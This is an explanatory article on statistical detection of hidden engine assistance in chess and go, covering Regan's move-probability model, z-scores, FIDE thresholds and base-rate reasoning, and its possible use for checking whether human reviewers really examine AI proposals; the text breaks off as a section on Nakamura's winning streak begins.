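# Statistical Detection of Hidden Engine Assistance in Chess and Go, and Its Use for Verifying Human Oversight of AI

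## Chess engines, hidden help and the human reviewer

Engine assistance is a player's secret use of advice from a computer program, called an engine, during a game of chess or go. Engines play both games far better than any human and can run on a phone, so an amateur who consults a hidden device for a few seconds can get a better move than a world champion would find. Chess federations and online platforms look for such help in players' moves, timing and device activity, and in what arbiters find or witnesses see. Outside games, hospitals, insurers and public offices ask people to check what AI systems produce. Anyone who wants to know whether those people really check can study similar material, a long record of decisions with some trace of how each person reached them. Whether the chess methods carry over to this use depends on how they work.

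### How an engine rates a move

An engine takes a position and returns a best move and a number for how good the position is. Stockfish, a free chess engine that has long been at or near the top of computer competitions, finds both by search. It works through its own possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. It puts a value on the position at the end of each line, then selects the move that leads to the best value, assuming the opponent also replies as well as possible. The number of lines grows so fast that no computer can follow them all. White has 20 moves at the start of the game, either side usually has 20 to 40 later on, and the practical limit of a complete search is perhaps ten half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn), according to the Stockfish project's FAQ. So the program drops most lines early and follows a few much deeper. This makes it very strong,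 but its best move is provisional, because a newer version, or the same version with another minute to run, may return a different one.

Chess engines state their ratings in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The unit began as a measure of material, with +100 meaning an advantage worth one extra pawn. Stockfish's developers have since tied it to results. A rating of +100 now stands for a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong engine, and 0 for a position where both sides have equal chances and nearly every game ends in a draw. Human players convert their advantages less reliably. Lichess, a free chess site, has published a gentler curve, which a user quotes in the forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* and which simplifies to

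chance of winning (%) = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × c))

where c is the rating in centipawns. An equal position comes out at 50% on this scale and an edge of 100 centipawns at about 59%.

Centipawn loss is how much worse a move is than the engine's best move. If the best move would leave a player at +40 and the move played leaves them at +10, the loss is 30. The average over a game is a rough measure of accuracy, and a very low average from a modest player attracts attention. However, the effect of a given loss depends on the position. On the Lichess curve, a slip of 200 centipawns from an equal position cuts the chance of winning from 50% to 32%. A slip from +800 to +600 cuts it only from 95% to 90%, and a sensible player who is winning easily may choose the simpler move on purpose.

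In go, players place stones to surround territory, and whoever has more points at the end wins. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, used the engine KataGo for go in the role that Stockfish has in chess. KataGo reports an estimated chance of winning and an expected margin in points, rather than a score in pawns. A go move can therefore be judged by how many points it loses or by how much it lowers the chance of winning, and the two measures can differ. Losing three points in a close game may decide it, but a player who is thirty points ahead can lose three with little effect on the chance of winning.

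### What an Elo rating predicts

To judge whether a player has found moves beyond their ability, one needs a number for the ability. Chess uses the Elo rating, which predicts scores between players. With a win worth one point and a draw half a point, the standard formula for a player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A player with a 200-point advantage should score about 76%, and one with a 400-point advantage about 91%. The calculation also runs backwards, from results to ratings. The Stockfish project gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, which is a convincing victory but a score of only 58.5%, or a gap of about 60 points.

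*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives human ratings as roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest, though the exact figures vary between pools of players. Some rating lists put a version of Stockfish from December 2022 above 4000. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the lists rate engines mostly by their games against other engines, and ratings from separate pools don't share a common anchor. Taken at face value, they imply that the best human would draw about one game in 160 and lose the rest. The Stockfish project considers the gap almost impossible to measure, because a human would have to keep playing until they had at least a handful of draws and wins.

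### Why hidden help leaves traces

"Computers not only play better, they play different," said Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master who has worked on cheating cases since 2006, in a talk quoted in *Ken Regan ’81* (Wenner, 2016). That difference helps distinguish a cheat from an honest player having a good day.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) measured how often versions of Stockfish would choose the same move as a human player. They used Lichess games by players rated between 1100 and 1900, leaving out opening moves and moves made in a rush. The engine matched the human move between 33% and 41% of the time. Stronger players' moves were only slightly more like the engine's: the deepest-searching version matched players rated 1900 about five percentage points more often than players rated 1100. Maia, a program they trained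 on human games, predicted up to 53% of the moves. Its latest successor, from Monroe and colleagues, reaches 57.1% on a different set of Lichess games. These results suggest that a player who copies an engine will play less like other humans.

Many moves give no evidence of whether a player used an engine. When an opponent captures a piece and there is one obvious way to take back, a beginner and Stockfish will make the same move. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that all their programs matched humans more often as the gap between the best and second-best moves grew. An honest player could match the engine on most turns in a game full of forced recaptures. The useful evidence comes from positions where the engine's move is good and people at the player's level usually miss it. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) describes suspicious play as a systematic departure from the way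 humans in general choose moves, or from the player's own past games, and warns against relying on engine agreement alone.

Engine help is also harder to detect among the strongest players, because some of the calculation that looks like a machine's is their own. Carlson combined the newest Maia model with Stockfish's evaluations of the candidate moves to predict the blitz moves of people rated above 3000 on Lichess. The combined model's first choice was right 66.1% of the time, against 60.1% for Maia alone. Carlson attributes the gain to the engine's search and not to extra training data.

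Even a baseline of honest human play needs checking. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg treated the Lichess database as virtually all genuine human play, which seems right for ordinary club players. But when Carlson checked the accounts behind games rated 3000 and above, between 76% and 98% of the raw data came from engine accounts that Lichess openly labels as bots or from accounts it had flagged for breaking its terms. Anyone who used those games as a sample of elite human play would have been studying mostly computers. These percentages don't measure cheating, since the bots are there legitimately.

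### Moves, telemetry and physical evidence

Investigators draw on three kinds of evidence. Evidence from moves is a pattern of play that is too good, or too much like an engine's, for the player's rating. Telemetry is recorded behaviour other than the moves, such as timing, clicks, window switches and where the player looks. Physical or witness evidence is a device an arbiter finds, a signal somebody sees, or a confession.

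For a long time, chess relied on physical evidence and suspicion to detect cheating. When Veselin Topalov accused Vladimir Kramnik of consulting a program on his trips to the bathroom during their 2006 world championship match, nobody had a statistical method that could test the charge. Wenner reports that Kramnik was later cleared. Regan began building his model during the scandal. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) describes how FIDE, the international chess federation, now uses it to compare the number of engine moves a player makes with the number predicted from the player's skill. FIDE's 2014 guidelines also brought metal detectors and cameras into tournament halls to detect devices such as Bluetooth receivers in caps. Online platforms have no hall to search, so they rely on moves and telemetry. Chess.com, the largest chess site, has required players in its prize events to run monitoring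 software called Proctor since September 2025, and its *Fair Play Update* (2025) for November reports significantly less cheating in those events since then.

### How many accounts Chess.com closes

Chess.com has 250 million registered users, who played 23,035,551 games against one another on a single day in February 2026, according to the site's *State of Chess* broadcast. In June 2026 it closed 148,623 accounts for breaking its fair-play rules, or about 5,000 a day, according to its monthly bulletin, *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026). *Fair Play Update* (2026) reported 130,000 closures for March, and *Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com* reported 163,856 for May.

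Closures have risen steeply over the longer term. *Chess.com Month in Review* (2021) counted 21,404 in October 2021, and *Another Busy Month Of Chess, Champions, And Achievements* counted 57,352 in July 2024. By June 2025 the figure was 119,000, according to the *Fair Play Update* (2025) for July. Closures measure enforcement, and both the site and its capacity to detect cheats have grown, so a sevenfold rise in under five years doesn't show that players have become seven times as likely to cheat. Closures also remain small as a share of players. TarjeiJS, in *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures*, put them at 0.3% of monthly active users in 2025. Titled players, who hold an official title such as master or grandmaster, accounted for only 18 of the closures in June 2026, and none of them was a grandmaster.

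Korley (2025) wrote in *Breaking Down 100,000 Closures a Month* that automatic rules accounted for 85% of closures, and a team of 30 people handled the harder cases. Half of the closed accounts had played 52 games or fewer, and nearly 40% were at most two weeks old. Some of those new accounts may well belong to people whose earlier accounts the site had already closed, so the number of closures may not match the number of cheats. The monthly totals also don't separate engine use from other breaches of the fair-play rules.

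*Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* reports that the site closed about 314,000 accounts in the first three months of 2025 and reviewed about 28,000 appeals, of which it granted 0.2%, or about 56. The share of appeals granted doesn't measure how many closures were mistakes, because appeals came to less than a tenth of closures, an honest player may have no way to prove innocence, and the company that closed the accounts also judged the appeals.

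In tournament halls, by contrast, Regan's software found only a handful of indications of cheating in 2015. It covered more than 31,000 performances, each consisting of one player's moves through a whole event. Help may be rarer where an arbiter is watching, or cheats there may hide it better, and the software's count can't show which.

### The person who checks an AI's work

At a health insurer, for example, an AI system might read each claim and propose a decision with a short reason, which a claims officer sees beside the file. Suppose the system proposes refusing a physiotherapy claim because the doctor's referral is missing. A careful officer looks for the referral in the attachments and approves the refusal only if it isn't there. An officer in a hurry reads "no referral" and approves the refusal without opening the attachments.

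Both are reviewers, people whose task is to check an AI's output and approve, change or reject it. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg expected people and AI to keep sharing work in some fields even after AI overtakes human experts, partly because regulations would require human oversight of important decisions. A reviewer's legal duties are a separate matter, but an insurer that employs claims officers to check proposals presumably wants the first kind of morning.

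Deference is accepting the AI's output without forming one's own judgment about it, as the hurried colleague did. It depends on how a decision was made, not on whether the decision was right. An officer who reads every file and then approves every proposal hasn't deferred, but one who approves them unread has deferred each time, even if the AI made no mistakes. A harder case is an officer who has learned over several months that the system almost never errs on dental claims, and so approves them without checking. This is still deference under the definition, because the officer has a judgment about the system, perhaps a sound one, but none about the particular claim. It may still be a reasonable use of the officer's time.

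Agreement with the machine is weaker evidence of misconduct in human review than in chess, because a reviewer normally has to see the AI's answer in order to check it, while a player must not see the engine's. When a club player keeps finding moves that club players miss, the match with the engine is evidence of cheating, because an honest player would have had to find those moves alone, and how often that happens can be estimated roughly from the player's rating. When a claims officer agrees with the AI, the innocent explanation is usually that the AI was right and the officer could see that it was. As the AI gets better, a careful officer will agree with it more often and become harder to distinguish from a colleague who never opens the file.

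If the referral really is missing, both officers record the same refusal, and no study of that decision alone can tell them apart. Claims officers also have nothing like an Elo rating. Chess analysts can estimate what an honest player would do because they have recorded games from millions of people who played without help. Once every file comes with an AI's proposal, the insurer stops collecting the unaided decisions it would need to work out how often its officers would have reached the same answer by themselves.

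## Scoring moves against an engine

Kenneth Regan's model predicts how often an honest player will choose the engine's moves, with a margin of error. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) name it as the only approved statistical method. The model uses only the player's rating and the values an engine gives to the available moves. For a given player, two positions with the same list of move values get the same prediction, even if the best move is a routine recapture in one and a queen sacrifice in the other.

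### From move values to probabilities

In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) used the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate up to 50 legal moves in each position, to a depth of 13 half-moves. An engine normally evaluates only its preferred move fully, but they needed to evaluate the others too, because a person's chance of finding the best move depends on how tempting the alternatives are. They excluded the first eight turns, which players often know by heart, as well as repeated positions and those where one side was more than three pawns ahead. The analysis took six to eight hours per game on one processor core.

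The next step is to measure the gap between each move and the best one, written δ. Regan and Haworth found in a sample of more than 150,000 games that people give away more when the position is already lopsided, so they shrink each difference according to how far the position is from equality. With values in pawns, and both moves on the same side of zero,

δ_i = |ln(1 + |v_1|) − ln(1 + |v_i|)|

where v_1 is the value of the best move and v_i the value of the move in question. If one value is positive and the other negative, the two logarithms add. A slip from +0.50 to +0.40 gives a δ of 0.069, while a slip from +3.00 to +2.90, also ten centipawns, gives only 0.025.

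The model then turns the gaps into probabilities:

p_i = p_1^exp((δ_i/s)^c)

Here p_1 is the probability that the player chooses the best move, and p_i is the probability of choosing move i. For the best move, δ is zero and the exponent is 1. As δ grows, the exponent grows, which makes p_i smaller because p_1 is below 1. The probabilities of all the moves must sum to 1, which determines p_1.

The parameters s and c describe the player. Regan calls s sensitivity, and a lower value means the player notices smaller differences between moves. He calls c consistency, and a higher value means the player makes fewer large mistakes.

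### One position with numbers

Suppose White has four sensible moves, worth +0.50, +0.40, +0.20 and 0.00. Their gaps are 0, 0.069, 0.223 and 0.405. For players rated 2200, roughly master level, Regan and Haworth's fitted values are s = 0.120 and c = 0.478. For the second move, 0.069 divided by 0.120 is 0.575, which becomes 0.768 when raised to the power 0.478, and the exponential of that is 2.15. The same steps give exponents of 3.84 and 5.99 for the other two moves, so

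p_1 + p_1^2.15 + p_1^3.84 + p_1^5.99 = 1

which holds when p_1 is about 0.564. The table adds the results for players rated 1600 (s = 0.168, c = 0.436) and 2700 (s = 0.080, c = 0.513).

| Value of move | δ | Rated 1600 | Rated 2200 | Rated 2700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.50 | 0 | 52.4% | 56.4% | 61.9% |
| +0.40 | 0.069 | 28.0% | 29.2% | 29.8% |
| +0.20 | 0.223 | 13.5% | 11.1% | 7.4% |
| 0.00 | 0.405 | 6.1% | 3.3% | 0.8% |

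An extra 1,100 rating points raise a player's chance of choosing the best move by less than ten percentage points. The relative difference is much larger for the worst move in the table, which the weaker player chooses about one time in 16 and the stronger player about one time in 120. Counting matches with the engine's best move is therefore a fairly blunt measure of skill on its own, and a good test also has to measure the size of the mistakes.

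If the three alternatives are instead all bad, at −1.50, the 2200 player's chance of finding the best move rises from 56% to 87%, even though the value of the best move is unchanged.

### Where the parameters come from

Regan and Haworth took games between players whose ratings were both close to a round number such as 2200 or 2300, and searched for the values of s and c that best reproduced the moves they chose. In *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (2024), Regan describes a larger training set of all available in-person games at classical speed from 2010 to 2019 between players rated near markers set every 25 points from 1025 to 2825. In-person games probably contain much less hidden engine use than online games, which makes them a sensible choice for training.

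The double exponential has an empirical justification. A formula more common in economics makes each probability a multiple of p_1 instead of a power of it. In *London Calling* (2018), Regan fitted both formulas to 10,289 moves from the London tournament of 1883. Both reproduced the share of best moves, 47.3%, because he had fitted them to it. The players chose the second-best move 16.9% of the time. The power formula predicted 17.4%, while the multiple formula predicted 10.9%, even with both s and c to adjust. Regan worries that a model built to get one number right may get related numbers wrong, and that people will use it to predict those too.

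The power formula is also flawed. It predicted 69 errors of four pawns or more at London, but the players made 35. It does not easily produce a p_1 close to 100%, even when a move is completely obvious, so the 87% in the example above is probably too low if the move is a simple recapture. In a game full of such moves, the model would then predict slightly too few matches, which would count unfairly against the player.

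Later versions also use how a move's value changes as the engine searches deeper. In *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (2023), Regan replaces the single value of each move with a list of its values at successive depths, because people can fall for a move that looks good at a shallow search but bad at a deep one. The basic formula always gives the engine's top move the highest probability. According to Regan's *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (2024), the model with the extra information predicts an inferior move instead in about 15% of positions, and its predictions are right two to three percentage points more often.

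### Expected matches and the z-score

Once every position has its probabilities, the rest is ordinary statistics. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, gives the expected number of matches and its standard deviation as

expected matches = Σ p_1,t

standard deviation = √( Σ p_1,t × (1 − p_1,t) )

where p_1,t is the chance of the best move on turn t and the sums run over all the turns. The z-score is the actual number of matches minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation.

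A player rated 2100 might make 200 relevant moves in a nine-game tournament. If 150 are in ordinary positions, with a 40% chance of matching the engine, and 50 are in clear-cut positions, with an 80% chance, the expected number of matches is 60 + 40 = 100. The variance is 150 × 0.24 + 50 × 0.16 = 44, so the standard deviation is 6.6. If the player matches the engine 120 times, the z-score is 20 / 6.6, or about 3.0.

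That calculation treats moves as independent, but they aren't fully independent because players carry out plans over several moves. Regan corrects for this by lowering the z-score by 10–15%, as he explained in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (2022). This reduces the z-score in the example to between 2.6 and 2.7. Honest play would produce a z-score of at least 3.0 about once in 740 performances, and one of at least 2.6 or 2.7 about once in 200 to 300. In *Littlewood's Law* (2013), Regan warns against reading such figures as the odds that a player cheated, which also depend on how common cheating is and how many people were tested.

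### Three tests on the same moves

The full method produces three z-scores, which FIDE combines into one.

Move matching counts how often the player chose the engine's first choice. It's the calculation just described.

The equal-top value test also accepts any other move that the engine rates as highly as its first-listed move. Between 8% and 10% of positions have more than one best move. Regan's *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* (2013) reports that when two moves tie, people choose the one listed first about 58% of the time, even though they can't see the list. Regan and Haworth suspected that the first-listed move often looks better at a shallow search, which is closer to what a person sees.

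The third test, average scaled difference, measures how much the player's moves lost. It compares the average δ of the moves played with the model's expected average, which is the sum of p_i × δ_i over every move in every position, divided by the number of turns. A cheat who regularly plays the engine's second or third choice to avoid attention, or who copies a different engine from the investigator's, will have a lower match count but may still make implausibly few mistakes.

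### Intrinsic Performance Ratings

The model can also run backwards, from moves to a rating. Regan fits s and c to one player's games in an event and then asks how large an average error a player with those values would make on a fixed set of positions from world championship games. The 2012 version converts the answer with

Intrinsic Performance Rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

An average error of 0.0572, the figure for players rated 2700, converts to a rating of 2689, and perfect play converts to 3571. The method uses fixed positions because a change in s can offset a change in c, so two players with different values of s and c may be equally strong.

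Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal shared first place at Montreal in 1979 with 12 points from 18 games. No engine could have helped them at the time. In Regan's 2013 analysis, Tal matched the engine on 61.6% of his moves, the highest rate in the tournament, and Karpov on 49.9%, the lowest by more than two points. Someone comparing only raw match rates would have suspected Tal. But the model predicted 56.8% for Tal and 51.0% for Karpov from the positions they faced, so differences in those positions explain about half the gap.

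Using a newer engine, Stockfish 11, Regan puts Karpov's Intrinsic Performance Rating at 2625 ± 155 and Tal's at 2730 ± 185. Their official ratings were 2705 and 2615, respectively. Karpov had the better sensitivity (s = 0.0156, against Tal's 0.0262), and Tal had the better consistency (c = 0.365, against Karpov's 0.307). These values can't be compared with the 2011 ones, which came from a different engine. The two rating ranges, based on only 18 games, overlap too much to show that Tal played better.

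A stronger signal came from four games that Sébastien Feller, a French player, played at the 2010 Olympiad. Cyril Marzolo confessed in 2012 to cheating on most moves of those games. Regan expected 60.1% of the 71 moves in question to match Rybka's choices and found that 71.8% did, which gave a z-score of only 2.18. The error test gave a z-score of 3.37. Regan mentions a rumour that the cheats had used another engine, which would explain why the match test gave the weaker result. The Intrinsic Performance Rating was 3240 for those moves and 2547 for Feller's other five games.

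### The quick screening and the full test

The full analysis takes hours per game, far too long to run on everyone in a large open tournament, so Regan first runs a quicker screening test. This test counts matches with the engine's moves and measures centipawn loss, by default from turn 9 to turn 60, and compares both with averages for the player's rating. The results can be ready within an hour of the end of the games. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* describes the screening test and the full analysis for arbiters.

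Regan's screening scores a performance on the scale of heads in 100 coin flips, with an expected score of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. Scores from 40 to 60 are normal. About one honest performance in 750 reaches 65, which Regan treats as an amber alert, and about one in 30,000 reaches 70. Even a very high score must be considered alongside the circumstances. In 2023, for example, the screening gave 75, a red alert, to a player rated in the 1400s who had scored four points from nine games.

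The average match rates used in screening vary less with rating than one might guess. A player rated 1400 can expect to match Stockfish 16 on 39% of moves, one rated 2100 on about 50%, and one rated 2800 on 61%. If a fifth of all positions have a forced or obvious best move that everybody finds, the match rate on the remaining positions ranges from almost 25% for the 1400 player to just over 50% for the 2800 player.

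The screening compares a player with the average for their rating, so it goes wrong when the games aren't average. In a different tournament, the 2100 player from the earlier example might face 100 ordinary positions and 100 clear-cut ones. An honest player would then match the engine 40 + 80 = 120 times on average. If the player makes exactly 120 matches, the full test returns a z-score of 0. The screening uses only the number of matches and compares it with about 100, the usual figure for 200 moves at this rating. It would therefore put the player 2.8 standard deviations too high, at a score of 64.

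Regan reports that when a case goes to the full test, the most common finding is that the player faced more forcing positions than usual. This raises the expected number of matches, and a screening score above 65 often becomes a z-score in the normal range. The full test also treats memorised openings in detail, as the British team league 4NCL points out in its *Article on Fair Play*. Regan considers only the full test fit for a statistical judgment, and he reports the screening on a different scale so that nobody mistakes the screening score for one.

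### Checking the model with "Frankenstein" players

Regan checks whether a z-score of 3 is as rare among honest players as the bell curve predicts. He builds artificial players, which he calls "Frankenstein players", from random games in the training set, usually 4, 9 or 16 per player, and calculates a z-score for each. None of them had engine help, so about one in 44 should score above 2 and about one in 741 above 3. Where high scores come up too often, he widens the standard deviation for that rating level. Regan has run millions of these trials, and in his 2022 talk he put the typical error in the model's probabilities at about 4% of their size.

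The trials are good evidence that the model rarely flags honest players whose ratings are accurate. They can't measure how many cheaters it catches, which Regan treats as a separate matter. They are also less informative about players whose ratings are wrong. A composite mixes games from slightly underrated and slightly overrated people, so the rating errors mostly cancel, but a real person's rating error skews the results of all their games in the same direction.

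The effect of an outdated rating grows with the number of games. Expected match rates rise by about 1.5 percentage points for every 100 rating points, so a junior who is 200 points stronger than their official rating will match about 3 percentage points more often than the model expects. Over 200 moves, that is six extra matches, or less than one standard deviation. Over 300 games with 30 relevant moves each, it is 270 extra matches, with a standard deviation of about 47, so an honest junior would get a z-score above 5. Regan says this is a problem for online events in which the same people play hundreds of games in half a year. When the pandemic froze official ratings, he began adjusting young players' ratings for their estimated improvement, adding 15 points a month for teenagers and more for younger children.

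### Why raw agreement misleads

Many accusations rest on much less than this, often on a single game and a free engine. Barnes and Hernandez-Castro (2015), in *On the limits of engine analysis for cheating detection in chess*, looked for games that were almost certainly honest but that an investigator could mistake for cheating. According to a chess blogger's summary, *Automatic detection of cheating* (2015), they ran 120,000 games, most from before 1950, through Stockfish at a shallow depth, then analysed the most suspicious more and more deeply until 250 remained.

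Some of those 250 look like strong evidence of cheating. Paul Morphy played ten perfect moves in a row after leaving known theory against Kennicott in 1857. Max Weiss played 26 in a row against Constant Burille in New York in 1889 and won. The search also found Walter Browne's win over Jan Timman at Wijk aan Zee in 1980.

If each move had a 50% chance of matching the engine's choice, the odds against a run of 26 matches would be about 67 million to one. If each had an 80% chance, the odds would be about 330 to one, and 120,000 games of that kind would contain hundreds of such runs. Weiss and Burille had exchanged queens by move 14, which tends to make the right move easier to find, and the method also gave credit for moves of about the same value as the engine's choice. Without an estimate of how hard the moves were, nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth.

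Barnes and Hernandez-Castro concluded that the moves of a single game, taken at face value, are generally unsafe as evidence of cheating. They also showed that no game has one definitive score for similarity to an engine, because the score changes with search depth and can change between identical runs if the engine uses several processor threads. The first conclusion applies less to Regan's method, which pools the moves of a whole event and allows for the difficulty of each position. The second applies to his method too. He uses a single thread, which makes the results repeatable, but other settings would still give different numbers. For example, Regan reported in a 2013 talk that Le Quang Liem, who scored only 3.5 points from nine games at the 2012 Aeroflot tournament, had a match rate there of 69.1% in one mode of analysis and 64% when the engine evaluated many moves at once.

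Tools that consult several engines make chance matches more likely. According to ChessBase's *Let's Check Engine Correlation*, users add analysis from their own engines to a shared database, and one setting does so specifically for moves that no earlier engine had chosen. Each addition can give a move another chance to match. In the worked position above, a 2200 player would choose one of the top three moves 97% of the time, so three engines that each preferred a different one of those moves could together match almost any move the player made. An accuser using a single engine can make the same mistake by counting a move that was only briefly its first choice during analysis. In *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play* (2022), Regan told the Los Angeles Times that the tool behind one set of allegations had a "huge positive bias" towards finding cheating,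 and that he mostly couldn't reproduce the results. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) cites Barnes and Hernandez-Castro on the same dangers, including selecting suspicious games after the fact and running many tests until one comes out positive.

### Maia as another baseline

Regan's model predicts human moves from an engine's evaluations of the moves. Maia learns to predict them directly from human games, and it uses the whole board position. In principle, an investigator could keep the z-score formula and use Maia to estimate p_1,t, the probability that someone with the player's rating would choose the engine's best move.

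The two baselines would differ most on strong moves that look unnatural. Suppose the best move is a quiet retreat and every alternative loses a pawn. Regan's basic formula gives the retreat a high probability because the alternatives are bad. Maia may give it a low probability because people at this level hardly ever consider it. If Maia's estimate is right, a player who keeps finding such moves is much more suspicious than Regan's model would indicate. Maia predicts human moves better than Stockfish does, so it probably captures a good deal that engine values leave out.

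But predicting the most likely move is easier than accurately estimating the probability of an unlikely one, and an accusation would depend on the unlikely ones. Suppose a player finds ten difficult moves and Maia gives each a 5% chance. If the moves are independent, the odds against finding all ten are about ten trillion to one. If the true chance was 20% each time, the odds are about ten million to one, so a fourfold error in each probability produces a millionfold error in the result. Maia was also trained on online games, which are mostly faster than tournament chess and include some cheating.

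Regan has kept the simpler model. He says in his 2022 talk that he accepted lower sensitivity and weaker predictions in return for results he can explain, and that neural networks have proved brittle. That seems reasonable for evidence that may end someone's career, since an accused player can at least ask which positions raised the score and check the arithmetic. Maia might well detect more cheating, but its probabilities would first have to pass the same kind of trials with composite players, at every rating and at tournament speeds.

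## What a high score proves

Honest play produces a z-score of 4.25 or more about once in 94,000 performances. The odds that a player with such a score cheated also depend on how common cheating is. Concluding from the rate alone that those odds are 94,000 to 1 is the prosecutor's fallacy. It confuses the share of honest players who get the score with the share of people with the score who are honest, and the two can be very different.

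### The thresholds in FIDE's rules

When there is no other evidence, FIDE presumes that a player cheated if the z-score is above 4.25 in online chess or above 5.00 in over-the-board (in-person) chess. The player then has to rebut the presumption. If there is other evidence, such as a witness or a hidden phone, a score of 2.50 or more may support it. These regulations have applied since 18 November 2024, and the FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission still cited them in July 2026, in *Case no. 12/2025*.

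An honest player is no more likely to reach a score of 4.25 online than in person. The threshold is higher for in-person play because investigators rarely find cheaters there. When cheaters are scarce, a larger share of the high scores comes from luck.

### From a rare score to the odds of cheating

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the effect:

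odds after the test = odds before the test × (share of cheats who reach the score / share of honest players who reach it)

Regan's working base rates are about 1 cheat in 50 players online and 1 in 10,000 over the board. If every cheat reached a score of 4.25, a million over-the-board performances would include 100 by cheats at that level and about 11 by honest players who reached it by luck. The odds that a player above 4.25 cheated would therefore be 100 to 11, or about 9 to 1. A million online performances would also include about 11 lucky honest ones, but 20,000 would be by cheats, so the odds would be about 1,900 to 1.

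| Z-score | Honest performances that reach it | Odds of cheating online | Odds of cheating over the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1 in 161 | about 3 to 1 | about 1 to 62 |
| 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 | about 1,900 to 1 | about 9 to 1 |
| 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | about 71,000 to 1 | about 350 to 1 |

Odds of 9 to 1 mean that one in ten of the players above the line is innocent. FIDE aims for 99% to 99.9% confidence, which it regards as enough for the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), the body that hears appeals in sports disputes. A score of 4.25 over the board would give only 90%, while the actual threshold of 5.00 gives 99.7%.

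For online chess, FIDE estimates the odds at its threshold as about 1,000 to 1, roughly half the figure in the table. A base rate of 1% instead of 2% would explain the difference, as would a test that detects only half of the cheaters.

A score of 2.50 over the board proves very little by itself, since the odds are still 62 to 1 that the player is honest. It is more useful when there are other grounds for suspicion. If an arbiter's observations already make it 10% likely that a player cheated, a score of 2.50 raises that probability to about 95%. But this calculation is valid only if the observations are independent of the moves. If the arbiter began watching because the player's moves looked too good, part of the 10% comes from the same moves as the score, and the calculation counts them twice.

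### Why the real odds are lower

The figures in the table are upper bounds, because some cheats don't reach the threshold. Feller's accomplice confessed, for example, yet neither of Feller's z-scores from the 2010 Olympiad reached even 4.25. If only one in five over-the-board cheats reaches 5.00, the odds that a player with that score cheated fall from 350:1 to about 70:1, a probability of just under 99%.

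The odds also depend on how well the model describes extremely rare results. Suppose honest scores vary 10% more than the model assumes. A reported 5.00 is then really about 4.55, which honest players reach once in about 365,000 performances instead of once in 3.5 million, and the odds drop below 40 to 1. Regan's trials with composite players can check the model well at a z-score of 3 but much less well at 5, because five million composites should produce only one or two scores that high. Outdated ratings, like that of the improving junior, are another source of error.

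The table also groups together everyone above a threshold. About two-thirds of the honest players who pass 4.25 will score less than 4.5, while cheats' scores probably range much higher. So a player who scores 4.3 is more likely to be innocent than the average player above 4.25, and a player who scores 6 is less likely.

### Many players and many tests

In a year with 100,000 honest performances, about three should score above 4 and about one above 4.25. A federation that investigated everyone above 4.25 would investigate at least one innocent player in about two years out of three. A score above 5.00 should occur by chance only about once in 35 years.

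The odds in the table already allow for the honest players, so the number of players doesn't change them. But with so many players, the existence of a few very high scores each year is no evidence that anyone cheated.

Testing the same person repeatedly is a bigger problem. An honest player has a 1 in 161 chance of scoring 2.50 or more in a given event, but about a 27% chance of doing so at least once in 50 events. An investigator who already suspects the player could look through those events and present the highest-scoring one as evidence. FIDE's rules allow the score to come from a single game, a series of games or a series of tournaments, so what a high score proves depends heavily on who chooses the games and whether they choose before seeing the results.

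Organisers are more likely to flag an honest player if they recalculate a score after every round and act as soon as it crosses a fixed line. *Chess Signatures of Play* proposes a running score that investigators can check as often as they like. The score starts at 1 and is multiplied, as new games come in, by factors that average no more than 1 for honest play. Ville's inequality guarantees that an honest player's score has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000, even over an unlimited number of games. The method kept false flags within its limit in simulations, but with real players the guarantee would depend on an accurate model of honest play.

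### How common cheating is in Titled Tuesday

The base rate of cheating is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of the cheats. Chess.com has estimated it for Titled Tuesday, its weekly blitz event for players with official titles. TarjeiJS reports in *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday* that the estimated rate was almost always above zero but below 2%. Between March 2023 and March 2024, Chess.com closed the accounts of 1.1% of participants for cheating.

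The estimate relies on "surplus overperformance". Some honest players will do better than expected at any event, and a statistical model can predict roughly how many. If more players overperform than predicted, the surplus is an estimate of the number of cheaters. For example, if the model predicts 50 overperformers in an honest field of 1,000 and 62 appear, the surplus is 12, or 1.2% of the field.

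This method can estimate how many people cheated without identifying any of them. In the example, 50 of the 62 overperformers are honest, so one picked at random would probably be innocent. Luck alone can easily move the number of overperformers by seven in either direction, so the company would need to combine many events. Underrated players would inflate the estimate, and it would miss cheats who got too little help to overperform.

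Chess.com found that 674 players overperformed at least once during the year, and it eventually closed the accounts of 3.6% of them (about 24 players) for cheating in Titled Tuesday. It closed the accounts of 0.7% (about 26) of the 3,666 players who never overperformed. Overperformers were about five times as likely to lose their accounts, but 96% of them kept theirs, and more than half of the players Chess.com caught had never overperformed.

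The company's figures fit FIDE's odds quite well. With a base rate of 1.1%, a z-score of 4.25 gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 that the player cheated. But the 1.1% counts people who cheated at any time in the year. If most of them cheated in only a few of the events they played, the rate for a single event would be lower, and so would the odds.

### Nakamura's winning streak

Starting in late 2023, Kramnik publicly questioned the results of several leading online players. His best-known target was Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster who streams many of his games and had scored 45.5 out of 46 in a run of online blitz games.

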